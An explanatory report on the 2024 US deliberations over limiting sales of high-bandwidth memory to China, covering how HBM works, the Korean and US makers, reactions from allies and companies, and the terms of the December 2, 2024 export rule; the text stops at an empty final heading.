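# The 2024 US deliberations over curbing high-bandwidth memory sales to China

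## What is high-bandwidth memory, and why could China still buy it in mid-2024?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a fast form of computer memory that sits beside the processor in nearly every advanced AI chip. It consists of several dies (thin pieces of silicon) of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, stacked and wired together vertically. SK hynix and Samsung Electronics of South Korea and Micron Technology of the United States make nearly all of it. On July 31, 2024, Bloomberg News reported that the Biden administration was considering limits on HBM sales to China, and on December 2 the US Commerce Department issued a rule imposing them. For about two years before the rule, the United States had restricted China's access to AI processors and the machines that make them, but Chinese companies kept buying the memory those processors need.

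### How HBM works

Samsung announced the first HBM2 product in January 2016 (Samsung, 2016). It had four DRAM dies stacked on a buffer die, through which data enters and leaves. The vertical wiring ran through holes in the silicon called through-silicon vias, and tiny solder bumps joined each die to the next. Each DRAM die had more than 5,000 of these holes, over 36 times as many as a die in Samsung's stacked version of ordinary memory. The finished unit is called a stack, and an AI chip usually carries several.

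A stack of high-bandwidth memory is fast because it has many wires, each carrying data at a modest rate. Over a thousand run between an HBM3E stack and its processor, according to *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. A circuit board cannot hold that many wires so close together, so chipmakers mount the memory and the processor side by side on an interposer, a thin layer that carries the wiring. The stacks must also sit right against the processor's edge to save time and energy. Only two of its four edges are free for them, so chipmakers fit in more memory by building upward.

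Bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can pass to the processor in a given time. For one stack, it equals the number of data lines multiplied by the speed of each line, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. HBM2E has 1,024 lines running at 3.6 gigabits per second, which gives about 460 gigabytes per second. According to TechSpot's *SK Hynix on track to deliver HBM3E this year, HBM4 in 2026*, every generation up to HBM3E kept the same 1,024 lines, so the gains in the table below came from running each line faster. The dates mark the start of mass production, as given by Samsung for HBM2 and by SK hynix for HBM2E and HBM3. The HBM3 bandwidth comes from the standard published by JEDEC, the industry's standards body. HBM3E was the newest generation in mid-2024; SK hynix had begun making it in volume that March.

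| Generation | Mass production began | Bandwidth per stack |
|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 2016 | 256 GB/s |
| HBM2E | 2020 | 460 GB/s |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 GB/s |
| HBM3E | 2024 | up to about 1,200 GB/s |

HBM is hard to make, which matters for any country that hopes to replace imports. The vertical holes take up room, so SK hynix's HBM3 holds 0.16 gigabits per square millimeter, compared with 0.296 for one of the company's ordinary DRAM dies. Taller stacks are also more likely to have faults. Patel and colleagues calculate that if each bonding step succeeds 99 percent of the time, only about 92 percent of eight-die stacks come out intact. TrendForce (2024), a market research firm, put HBM yields 20 to 30 percent below those of DDR5, the current standard for main memory, and HBM's production cycle one and a half to two months longer than DDR5's.

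### Why an AI chip idles without it

A language model consists of billions of stored numbers called weights. To produce each token (a word or a piece of one), the processor reads the weights from memory, along with a cached record of the conversation so far. It then does a fairly small amount of arithmetic on this data and repeats the process for the next token.

Nvidia's H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of about 3,000 gigabytes per second, so reading the whole memory once takes about 27 milliseconds. If a model and its cache fill that memory, the chip can generate at most about 37 tokens per second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic units are. With a tenth of the bandwidth, it could generate fewer than four, and the arithmetic units would be idle nearly all the time. Operators get more out of the hardware by serving many users at once, because the chip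 can then read the weights once for all of them, but each user adds a cache that the chip must also read. Patel and colleagues conclude that memory bandwidth, more than computing power, limits most work of this kind.

Leaving AI processors waiting for data is expensive. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, points out that AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that a large data center may hold 100,000 of them. No operator at that scale could accept processors that stand idle 90 percent of the time. CSIS also cites an estimate by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. Even if China succeeded in making its own processors, each one would still need several stacks of HBM, which in 2024 came almost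 entirely from abroad.

### The three makers, and China's own

SK hynix and Samsung together held about 90 percent of the world HBM market in 2024, and Micron held the rest (Jo, 2024, *US ups pressure on South Korea to join China chip curbs*, Korea Herald). In 2023, the two Korean firms each had factory capacity for 45,000 wafers a month, compared with 3,000 for Micron, according to TrendForce figures in Asia Business Daily's *TrendForce "HBM Share in DRAM Sales to Rise to 20% This Year"*.

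SK hynix had over 90 percent of the market for HBM3, a newer generation, and most of Nvidia's orders. Samsung was struggling to get its most advanced HBM through Nvidia's qualification tests, according to *Export Controls and HBM*, a December 2024 article by the Washington-based analyst Ray Wang. This helps to explain why Samsung became China's main supplier. Jo quotes Nori Chiou, an investment director at White Oak Capital Partners, as saying that American AI companies had already booked the other makers' capacity. Chinese demand was also mostly for HBM2 and HBM2E, which Samsung could readily supply.

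Estimates of how much HBM China bought are hard to reconcile. A source told Reuters that China took about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM sales in the first half of 2024, and Wang puts China's share of Samsung's HBM revenue for the year at 20 percent. Yet Wang also estimates that Chinese-designed AI chips accounted for only about 1 percent of the world's HBM use. Samsung was one of the two biggest makers, so a fifth of its output should be well over 1 percent of the world total. Stockpiling may explain part of the difference, since stockpiled memory has been sold but not yet used. Neither Samsung nor SK hynix disclosed its HBM sales in China, so the true volume is uncertain, but China probably mattered more to Samsung's HBM business than to SK hynix's or Micron's.

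In 2023 Beijing banned Micron's memory chips from critical infrastructure, and the company then refrained from selling HBM to China, according to unnamed people in a July 31, 2024 Bloomberg report carried by Central Maine. Micron declined to comment. If the account is right, a US control that bound only American companies would have stopped almost no HBM sales to China, because the HBM reaching China came from Korean companies.

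China's leading DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), was only beginning to make HBM2. The Bloomberg report described it as capable of doing so. Wang wrote in December 2024 that CXMT had recently begun mass production, whereas Patel and colleagues date volume production of its eight-die HBM2 to the first half of 2025. Samsung had first mass-produced HBM2 in 2016, and Wang estimates the gap at six to eight years. He blames a lack of investment more than export controls. HBM had few buyers before the AI boom, and even Samsung dissolved its HBM team in 2019 because it saw little future in the product.

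### How a US rule can reach a Korean chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, works mainly through licenses. A company that wants to ship a product to China must first check whether US export rules apply to it. If they do, the company looks for the product on the Commerce Control List, where each entry sets out technical features and the countries for which a seller needs a license. It must also check the buyer and the intended use, because either can create a license requirement even where the list entry does not. If the sale needs a license and no exception fits, the company may not ship until BIS approves its application. BIS decides some applications case by case. For others it announces a presumption of denial, which is close to a ban because BIS refuses the application unless there is a strong reason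 to approve it.

The check on the buyer relies largely on the Entity List, which names organizations that the US government believes are acting against its national security or foreign policy interests, or are at significant risk of doing so. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) explains that a committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and where appropriate the Treasury, adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote. Anyone who sells a listed organization goods that fall under US export rules then needs a license, often for items that an unlisted Chinese company could buy without one.

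Foreign direct product rules extend US export controls to some goods made abroad, which can include memory that a Korean company makes in South Korea. There are several such rules, and each has two parts, one about how the item was made and one about where it is going. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product (FDP) Rule as it Relates to the Entity List* (2022), for example, a foreign-made item meets the production test if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant in which a major component is itself the product of such technology or software. The bureau defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. The rules bind non-US companies as well as American ones.

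Samsung and SK hynix both rely on American suppliers. The Bloomberg report cited Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip design software, and Applied Materials, which sells chipmaking equipment. A stack designed with covered US software or made on covered US equipment can therefore meet the production test even if it never leaves Asia. But that alone does not create a license requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that these rules apply only to specific combinations of items, destinations, end users or end uses. In mid-2024, no rule covered HBM sales to China as a whole.

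### The controls of October 2022 and October 2023

BIS had built its controls around processors. Its rule of October 7, 2022, added entry 3A090 to the control list for chips that met both of two thresholds. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers involved. A chip performing 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second would reach it. The second was a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second to or from chips "other than volatile memories". Volatile memory, which includes the DRAM in HBM, loses its contents when the power goes off. A processor's connection to its HBM therefore did not count toward the transfer rate. An HBM stack on its own is not a processor and fell far short of the required processing score.

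The 2022 rule covered memory only as something that China might manufacture. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), suppliers now needed a license to ship to certain factories in China, including those making DRAM with a half-pitch (a measure of how finely the circuits are drawn) of 18 nanometers or less. License applications for Chinese-owned plants faced a presumption of denial. This made it harder for a company like CXMT to produce advanced DRAM, but Chinese buyers could still order finished HBM from South Korea.

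A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the processor controls. Under the changes described in its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), the transfer rate no longer counted, and a chip needed a license if it exceeded either the old processing threshold or a new one for performance density, which relates processing power to chip area. BIS also extended the license requirement to the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, and expanded the rules to cover more chipmaking tools and more countries. The rules still set no country-wide limit on HBM, as CSIS observes.

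BIS probably left HBM out of the first rule partly because it was a niche product when officials drafted the rule. By TrendForce's figures, HBM made up 2.6 percent of DRAM sales in 2022 and 8.4 percent in 2023, with 20.1 percent expected for 2024. Controls on finished AI chips also seemed to solve much of the problem, because chips such as the H100 have HBM in the same package, so blocking their sale also blocks the sale of the memory inside them.

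That reasoning fails once a Chinese company has its own processor. The company could design the processor, have it made by Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, order HBM2E from Samsung, and join the two in one package. The export control on processors didn't apply because the processor was made in China, and selling the imported memory to most buyers required no license.

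Huawei, which makes China's best-known AI chips, the Ascend line, was a partial exception. The company had been on the Entity List since 2019, and in 2020 BIS attached a foreign direct product rule to its entry. A Korean maker using covered US tools therefore needed a license to sell HBM to Huawei, or to anyone else if it knew the HBM would go into Huawei's products. Even so, CSIS describes Huawei as getting its HBM from the three big makers, "most notably Samsung", and Wang writes that the latest Ascend chips used HBM2 and HBM2E from SK hynix and Samsung. In July 2024 Bloomberg still called it unclear who supplied Huawei's HBM. The 2020 rule was a weak barrier because it depended on what the seller knew about the final customer, and HBM was on open sale to other Chinese companies.

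## What did the 2024 reports say was planned, and how did companies and governments react?

The plan to stop unrestricted sales of HBM to China took shape over the spring and summer of 2024. Most of what the public learned about it came from Bloomberg and Reuters reports that cited unnamed sources. The earliest of these reports concerned chipmaking equipment, not finished memory.

### From chipmaking tools to memory

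In April, Bloomberg reported that Washington had asked South Korea to restrict exports to China of equipment and technology for making advanced chips. According to the article, which Fortune carried, the restrictions would apply to technology for making logic chips more advanced than 14 nanometers and DRAM more advanced than 18 nanometers, in line with the 2022 US measures. Samsung and SK hynix could have kept selling HBM to Chinese customers under such an arrangement. The two governments had discussed the request in depth in March, and the US wanted an agreement before the G7 summit in mid-June. South Korean officials hesitated because China was their country's largest trading partner and might retaliate while Samsung and SK hynix still had operations there. China's foreign ministry publicly urged South Korea to make "independent decisions".

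On June 11, Bloomberg reported that US officials were discussing limits on HBM sales to China, in an article carried by the trade journal AJOT. Some of its sources called the talks "early-stage" and said it was unclear whether a rule could come together. The article was mostly about a planned rule on gate-all-around transistors, a new design in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on all sides. Chipmakers expected to start mass-producing chips with these transistors within a year, and US officials wanted to keep the technology from China before it reached the market. That rule was further along. BIS had already sent a draft to a committee of industry experts, and industry officials had criticized the first version as too broad. Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 2.5 percent after the report and AMD's fell 1.9 percent, but the drops are poor evidence of how investors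 viewed limits on memory because the main news was about transistors.

A week later, Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce who oversaw US export controls, was preparing to visit Tokyo and The Hague. According to Bloomberg's *Tech war*, he would ask both governments to put more limits on what Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASML of the Netherlands could do in China, and would draw attention to Chinese factories developing HBM. The two companies' machines help make the DRAM dies in each HBM stack. Besides CXMT and Huawei, the article named Wuhan Xinxin, a subsidiary of the memory maker Yangtze Memory Technologies, as a company working on HBM.

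By mid-June, US officials were discussing two ways to limit China's access to HBM. They could try to keep Chinese companies from making it, which required help from Japan and the Netherlands, or stop them from buying it, which depended almost entirely on South Korea.

### The reports of July 31

Bloomberg's *U.S. Weighs Restrictions on China's Access To AI Memory Chips* (2024) reported that the administration was considering unilateral restrictions that would keep Micron, SK hynix and Samsung from supplying HBM to Chinese companies. The restrictions would cover HBM2 and every later generation, as well as the tools for making HBM. The sources stressed that officials had made no final decision. Chinese demand was mostly for HBM2 and HBM2E, so the restrictions would have covered nearly all the HBM that Chinese companies were buying.

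The administration also planned to lower the threshold at which DRAM counts as advanced, so that the controls would cover more of it. Some of the sources said this change and the limits on HBM tools were meant to hold back CXMT. HBM is made of stacked DRAM dies, so a company that cannot get the equipment to make good DRAM will struggle to make good HBM, however well it stacks the dies.

It was still unclear which legal authority Washington would use against the Korean companies. Bloomberg mentioned one possibility, the foreign direct product rule, which can extend US controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

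The other open question was whether HBM could still enter China inside a finished AI chip. Samsung was supplying HBM3 for Nvidia's H20, a less powerful processor that US rules allowed Nvidia to sell to Chinese customers. If the new rule exempted memory inside such chips, Chinese companies could still get Samsung's HBM3 by buying Nvidia's processors, but Huawei could not order it for its own. Without an exemption, the rule would effectively ban H20 sales to China.

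The HBM measure was part of a larger package, which the sources said the administration would probably release as soon as late August. The package included sanctions on more than 120 Chinese firms, new limits on chipmaking equipment and a list of components that China needed to keep producing chips. Asked about the plans, the Commerce Department said it was "continually assessing the evolving threat environment" and remained committed to working with allies. It neither confirmed nor denied the HBM measure.

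Reuters had described the equipment part of the package earlier the same day. Its account, carried by RTÉ as *New US rule on foreign chip equipment exports to China*, says the draft would expand the foreign direct product rule to bar exports from many countries to about half a dozen of China's most advanced chip factories. It would affect shipments from Israel, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia, but exempt Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and more than 30 other countries. The draft would also lower the amount of US content that brings a foreign product under US control, so a machine could need a license simply because it contained a chip with American technology. Both sources said the rule was still a draft and could change.

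South Korea's exemption applied to chipmaking equipment. Exempting its memory as well would have defeated the HBM measure, which Bloomberg described as designed to stop Samsung and SK hynix from selling to China. Later reporting was less clear. In *China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls*, a Bloomberg article of September 2, Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki (2024) listed HBM and equipment together among the planned measures and wrote that these had "a carveout for allies", but did not specify whether it covered memory.

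### What investors and companies did

The largest share-price moves on July 31 came from news about the equipment rule, not HBM. ASML rose 6.5 percent in morning trading in Amsterdam and Tokyo Electron closed 7.4 percent higher because investors had learned that the rule would probably spare both companies. The HBM report reached South Korea on Thursday, August 1. Samsung's shares fell 0.95 percent that day and SK hynix's fell 0.67 percent, according to Jin's Korea JoongAng Daily article *U.S. reportedly considering restricting HBM exports to China*. Daily declines of less than 1 percent are common, so these give little sign that investors expected serious harm.

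Among the memory makers, Micron declined to comment on the Bloomberg report, and Samsung and SK hynix did not immediately respond. A week later, both Korean companies declined to comment when Reuters asked about Chinese purchases.

Samsung discussed its HBM business in detail on its earnings call on the morning of July 31, before the Bloomberg report appeared, but export controls on HBM did not come up. In its *Q2 FY2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024), Samsung Electronics forecast that its HBM revenue would be about 3.5 times as high in the second half of the year as in the first. It expected most of the growth to come from HBM3E, which would rise from around 15 percent of its HBM sales in the third quarter to more than 60 percent in the fourth.

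If Samsung met its forecast, a smaller share of its HBM revenue would be at risk. Chinese customers provided about 30 percent of that revenue in the first half, by the Reuters figure. If they spent the same amount in the second half and Samsung met its forecast, their share would fall to about 9 percent. But the forecast depended on customers accepting HBM3E, and they were still evaluating Samsung's eight-die version. If the new product was late, Samsung would need its Chinese sales of older memory for longer.

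The 30 percent figure came from one unnamed source in the August 6 Reuters report *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (Yang, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024). Three sources said that Huawei, Baidu and Chinese start-ups were stockpiling Samsung's HBM, and that their purchases had risen since early 2024. The buyers ranged from satellite manufacturers to Tencent. One source named Haawking, a chip design start-up that had recently placed an order. Another said that Huawei was using Samsung's HBM2E in its Ascend chips, although Huawei had been under special US restrictions since 2020. The reporters could not determine the volume or value of the stockpiles. By this account, Chinese companies were preparing for controls months before Bloomberg described a specific HBM measure.

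Samsung was more exposed to the proposed curbs than its rivals because it was selling China older memory, mainly HBM2E, and would have had trouble finding other buyers when American AI companies mostly wanted newer generations. SK hynix had already sold all its HBM for 2024 and nearly all for 2025, so it could probably have lost its Chinese customers without being left with unsold memory. Micron no longer had Chinese HBM customers. Samsung could also have lost sales of the HBM3 it supplied for Nvidia's H20 if the rule covered memory inside finished chips.

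Company accounts published in August showed a surge in Chinese purchases, but they are only indirect evidence of HBM stockpiling. *China spends big on Samsung, SK Hynix chips in first half* (Che, 2024) reports that Samsung's revenue from China rose 82 percent from a year earlier, to 32.35 trillion won ($24.1 billion), and SK hynix's rose 122 percent, to 8.6 trillion won. Samsung's total includes phones and home appliances as well as chips. Memory prices were also recovering, which raised revenue even without an increase in the number of chips sold. Samsung was China's main HBM supplier, but SK hynix had the larger percentage increase, which suggests that ordinary memory explains much of the rise.

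South Korean industry sources described HBM exports to China as too small to matter much for either company's overall results. This is compatible with the Reuters figure, since 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue was a far smaller share of its total revenue. The industry worried more about later years. Asia Business Daily's *US Signals Additional Sanctions on Chinese HBM... Korean Companies on Alert* described a fear that losing Chinese demand would lower HBM prices everywhere and reduce profits on sales to other customers. SK hynix was nearly sold out through 2025, so that danger was probably not immediate.

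### Beijing, Seoul and Washington

China's first official response, on July 31, concerned chipmaking equipment and came before Bloomberg published its HBM report. A Reuters reporter had asked foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian about the planned equipment rule and its exemptions for allies. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 31, 2024* (2024) quotes Lin as accusing the United States of politicizing trade and coercing other countries. He said that "containing and going after China will not stop China's development" and would only make the country more determined to innovate. The next day, Lin criticized a "tech blockade against China" in reply to a question about Japan, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on August 1, 2024* (2024).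 Nobody asked about HBM on either day, so Lin's remarks show Beijing's general position on chip controls and not a specific answer to the memory plan.

The South Korean government did not reject new controls, but it wanted something in return. In a Bloomberg interview carried by The Japan Times, Trade Minister Cheong Inkyo said countries and companies that tried to comply with US policy in good faith should receive "some kind of carrots". In the full interview, in AJOT, he would not name the incentives he wanted or confirm that the two governments were discussing the newest technology. He said Seoul would look for ways to minimize the effect on its companies, and noted that China accounted for roughly half of South Korea's semiconductor sales.

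Seoul had won concessions in 2023, when Washington gave Samsung and SK hynix indefinite waivers to ship equipment to their own chip plants in China. Those waivers did not settle whether the companies could sell HBM to Chinese customers. The United States was also subsidizing HBM production at home. *SK Hynix’s Latest CHIPS Act Funding Helps Land HBM Chips* (Ramage, Korea Economic Institute of America, August 2024) describes federal funding for an SK hynix plant in West Lafayette, Indiana. The funding rewarded investment in America but did not directly replace lost sales in China, which were mainly Samsung's.

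The July reports had relied on anonymous sources, but on September 10 Estevez, who oversaw export controls, spoke publicly about HBM at a conference on economic security in Washington. He noted that two of the three companies making it were Korean, and said it was important for their capacity to be "available for our own needs as well as the needs of our allies". He did not announce a ban, but South Korean chipmakers, which made most of the HBM, spent the next day trying to work out whether he meant that new restrictions were imminent.

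Cheong, who also attended the conference, told reporters that controls on HBM "can have a big impact on us", Jo reported. He would not comment further before an official announcement, but he expected the two governments to discuss the matter and said Estevez had promised to address Korean companies' concerns. Estevez also urged South Korea to adopt the controls on quantum computing, advanced chipmaking equipment and 3D printing that Washington had announced on September 5, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Urges South Korea to Develop HBM for US Alliance*. HBM was therefore one of several subjects the two governments could bargain over.

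### Why Japan and the Netherlands fought over equipment

No Japanese or Dutch company was a major HBM maker, so a ban on HBM sales to China would have cost the two countries little directly. Their dispute with Washington was about chipmaking machines. Both countries had restricted some sales after the US controls of 2022. Japan, for example, limited exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, according to Lincoln Daily News' *US pushes Netherlands, Japan to further restrict chipmaking equipment to China*. Washington now wanted ASML and Tokyo Electron to stop repairing restricted machines already in China, as US companies were required to. Chipmaking machines need spare parts and regular maintenance, so a servicing ban could gradually reduce the output of factories that had bought their equipment legally.

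The two governments resisted for months. In June, they wanted to assess the effects of the existing controls and wait for the US presidential election in November before acting, as Asia Business Daily's *China AI Chip Development Completely Blocked* reported. In July, US officials were telling them that Washington might apply the foreign direct product rule to Tokyo Electron and ASML if they did not tighten their controls, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by Quartz. Fortune's *US preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals* (2024) later described the threat as a "hardball negotiation tactic" and said that both countries saw the step as a severe overreach. The Americans hoped the allies would respond by imposing their own controls, so that the US would never have to carry out the threat.

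The pressure had some effect in the Netherlands. By late August the Dutch government reportedly planned to let some of ASML's licenses for servicing and spare parts in China expire at the end of the year, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML faces more restrictions in China*. On August 30, however, Prime Minister Dick Schoof told reporters that the government would weigh ASML's economic interests, which he called "extremely important", before deciding on further restrictions, Reuters reported.

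Leonard and colleagues reported that senior Chinese officials had also repeatedly warned their Japanese counterparts of severe economic retaliation if Tokyo placed further limits on selling and servicing equipment. Toyota had privately told the Japanese government that China might cut off minerals needed to make cars. China had done something similar in 2010, when it suspended rare-earth exports to Japan during a territorial dispute. US officials were working with Tokyo on a plan to secure mineral supplies, and expected to reach an agreement on equipment by the end of the year.

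Commercial competition made the equipment dispute harder to settle than the one over HBM. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the main American toolmakers, argued that unilateral US restrictions would disadvantage them against foreign companies that could still serve Chinese factories. Two California Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Alex Padilla, raised the complaint in a letter to the Commerce Department on August 13. They urged the administration to use all its leverage to win the allies' cooperation and said they would support tariffs on competing foreign tools if necessary. Micron had no comparable complaint about an HBM ban because it would lose almost no sales.

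Kim Yang-paeng, a researcher at the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade, argued that South Korea, unlike Japan and the Netherlands, relied too heavily on exports to China to align fully with US controls. He overstated the difference, since ASML and Tokyo Electron had also greatly increased their sales to China, and the Dutch and Japanese governments were resisting too. South Korea's position on HBM differed mainly because its companies dominated the market, so the US needed either South Korea's cooperation or a rule that bound those companies directly.

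The HBM measure nevertheless became tied to the equipment dispute because the HBM and equipment controls were part of the same package. By early September, US officials were holding two sets of talks with Japan and the Netherlands, one on servicing and a second to persuade them to match the new American measures. US industry and some Democratic lawmakers wanted an agreement with the allies before the administration acted alone. This probably helps explain why the administration issued no rule in late August, even though officials still planned to restrict HBM.

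## How did the plan become the rule of December 2, 2024, and what does that rule restrict?

Officials had hoped to release the export control package in late August, but it came out on December 2, 2024, and included the limits on HBM. Less than two weeks earlier, Washington's main business lobby still expected those limits to come out separately.

### The last weeks of deliberation

On Thursday, November 21, the US Chamber of Commerce emailed its members that it expected new export rules before Thanksgiving, a week later. The rules could add up to 200 Chinese chip companies to the Entity List, according to an excerpt that Reuters saw (Alper, *Chamber of Commerce sees new US export crackdown on China, email says*). The Chamber expected limits on HBM to follow in December as part of a broader AI package.

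Bloomberg gave a different account on November 27. *U.S. preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals* (Hawkins, 2024) reported that the equipment controls and some HBM provisions would come in the same package, possibly the following week. Its sources also said that officials would leave CXMT off the Entity List and that the timing and content of the rules had changed several times. The rule published five days later matched this account.

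The Chamber correctly predicted that the HBM limits would come in December, but they did not come separately as it had expected. Officials may have merged two rules late in the process, or the Chamber may have confused the HBM measure with another one. BIS did publish a separate framework on the worldwide spread of AI chips in January 2025 but never enforced it, according to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

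The known causes of the delay have little to do with memory. Hawkins mentions months of internal deliberation, negotiations with Japan and the Netherlands, and intense lobbying by American toolmakers, who warned of catastrophic harm to their business. The negotiations and lobbying were about chipmaking equipment and which Chinese companies to put on the Entity List. No report named a dispute over HBM as a reason for the delay, so the memory controls were probably delayed because they were in the same package. By late November, Donald Trump had won the presidential election, and Japan and the Netherlands showed little interest in a deal with the outgoing administration, which went ahead without one.

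BIS issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. BIS had not published a draft for comment, so the public first saw the exact HBM terms on the day the rule took effect. Comments were accepted until January 31, 2025.

### Which memory the rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security added HBM to the control list as entry 3A090.c, next to the AI processors in 3A090.a and 3A090.b. It explained that AI chips designed in China relied on imported HBM, which the earlier controls had not restricted, and that it wanted to slow China's efforts to produce such chips domestically.

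The entry covers any HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. The formula is:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack (GB/s) ÷ area of the stack (mm²)

If the stack comes in a package, the seller uses the area of the package. BIS said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold. Ordinary DRAM chips fall far below it. The entry also covers stacked memory that does not follow the industry's HBM standard, so a manufacturer cannot escape the control by slightly changing the design and renaming the product.

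BIS chose density because a limit on bandwidth alone would have been easy to avoid. If the limit had been 400 gigabytes per second per stack, an HBM2E stack, at 460, would have exceeded it. But a manufacturer could have made stacks with half the area and half the bandwidth, and a chip designer could have fit two of them into the space of one. Each would have delivered 230 gigabytes per second, within the limit, and the processor would have received as much data as before. Halving both bandwidth and area leaves density unchanged, so under the density limit the smaller stacks still need a license.

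Product data allow estimates of bandwidth density for the older generations. In slides for SK hynix, Tran lists the fastest of the company's early HBM2 stacks at 256 gigabytes per second. With HBM2's footprint of roughly 92 square millimeters, the density is about 2.8 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. For HBM2E, ServeTheHome reports an SK hynix figure of 460 gigabytes per second, and a package of 10 by 11 millimeters makes the density about 4.2.

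HBM2 and HBM2E are therefore both above 2 and need a license. HBM2 is below a second threshold, 3.3, under which a seller may qualify for an exception to the license requirement, but HBM2E is above it. These classifications do not depend on exact measurements. At 256 gigabytes per second, HBM2 stays between the two thresholds for any footprint from 78 to 127 square millimeters, and HBM2E would fall below 3.3 only if its footprint were at least about 140 square millimeters.

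The exception's cutoff does not exactly match the divisions between HBM generations. The 256-gigabyte-per-second stack runs each of its 1,024 data lines at 2 gigabits per second. A stack of the same size running at 2.4 gigabits per second would still be HBM2, but its bandwidth density would be just over 3.3, so it could not use the exception.

The country-wide controls begin at 2, not at 3.3 as CSIS says; 3.3 is only the upper limit for the exception. HBM2 therefore needs a license for China unless the seller meets every condition of the exception. CSIS is right about the practical aim, though. Government officials confirmed to it that they meant to allow HBM2 exports under strict checks, while the rule would stop sales of HBM2E and everything newer.

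### Who needs a license, and who can get one

BIS used an existing rule to bind the Korean companies. Since October 2022, its advanced-computing foreign direct product rule had covered certain foreign-made chips, including those in entry 3A090. Once HBM was added to that entry, the rule could cover it too. CSIS notes that Samsung and SK hynix make all their chips with American equipment. An HBM stack that Samsung makes in South Korea and ships to Shanghai therefore needs a US license, just as a Micron stack does.

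The license requirement applies to shipments to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. It also covers Chinese companies' purchases abroad. Huawei, in CSIS's example, cannot avoid the rule by buying advanced HBM through a subsidiary in Vietnam. A Vietnamese company with no Chinese parent can usually import the same memory without a license.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews license applications according to who owns the recipient. It presumes approval for companies in China whose headquarters and ultimate parent are outside Macau and the D:5 countries, such as the Chinese plant of an American or Korean firm. It presumes denial for all others. BIS expected the whole rule, including the equipment controls, to bring in only about 75 more applications a year, which suggests that it expected most sellers to give up restricted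 sales rather than apply for a license.

BIS also issued a temporary general license that lets foreign-owned companies keep handling HBM in China without applying for individual licenses. They may assemble, test and distribute products there if the final users of the memory are outside China and are not Chinese companies. Consumer electronics and other products that are not on the advanced-computing list may go to users anywhere. BIS set the HBM part of the license to expire on December 31, 2026.

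The rule took effect on December 2, but sellers did not have to comply with the HBM provisions until December 31, so Chinese buyers had four more weeks to import memory legally. Goods already in transit on January 6, 2025, also fell under the old terms if they arrived by February 3. BIS has since revised its advanced-computing controls, beginning with the rule described in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), so the terms given here are those of December 2024.

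### The exception for older HBM

License Exception HBM lets a company ship memory with a density below 3.3 without applying for a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security attached conditions to each stage of the sale:

- **Seller:** It must have its headquarters in the United States or in a country on a list of close US partners, which includes South Korea. Its ultimate parent cannot be in Macau or a D:5 country.
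- **Buyer:** The company that designs the finished chip must buy the memory directly from the seller. Distributors are excluded, as are companies that other US rules bar from receiving it, which rules out Huawei.
- **Packaging site:** The seller must ship the memory straight to the plant that will join it to a processor. That plant cannot be a Chinese facility that also makes advanced chips.
- **Finished chip:** It must stay below the performance thresholds for controlled AI processors, with a narrow allowance for packaging that the temporary general license permits.

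The remaining steps depend on who owns the packaging plant. An American or allied company must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the finished chips to the designer. Any other plant, including a Chinese-owned one, must send the chips back to the memory seller, which counts the stacks and forwards the chips to the designer.

For example, a Chinese company that designs networking chips might buy 10,000 HBM2 stacks from Samsung and have a Chinese firm package them. The finished chips would first go back to Samsung. If more than 100 stacks, or 1 percent of the order, were missing, Samsung would have to hold the chips and stop further HBM shipments to both companies until it could explain the gap. If it could not, it would have to report the gap to BIS within 60 days of finding it.

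These conditions are meant to stop a buyer from ordering HBM2 for a permitted product and putting it in an AI chip. They also make the exception slow and expensive to use. BIS expected only about ten discrepancy reports a year. The rule restricts the performance of the finished chip, not its purpose, although CSIS writes that buyers cannot use the memory for AI at all. A processor that performs fewer than 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second is below every threshold in 3A090, so a modest AI chip could qualify.

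### Memory inside a finished processor

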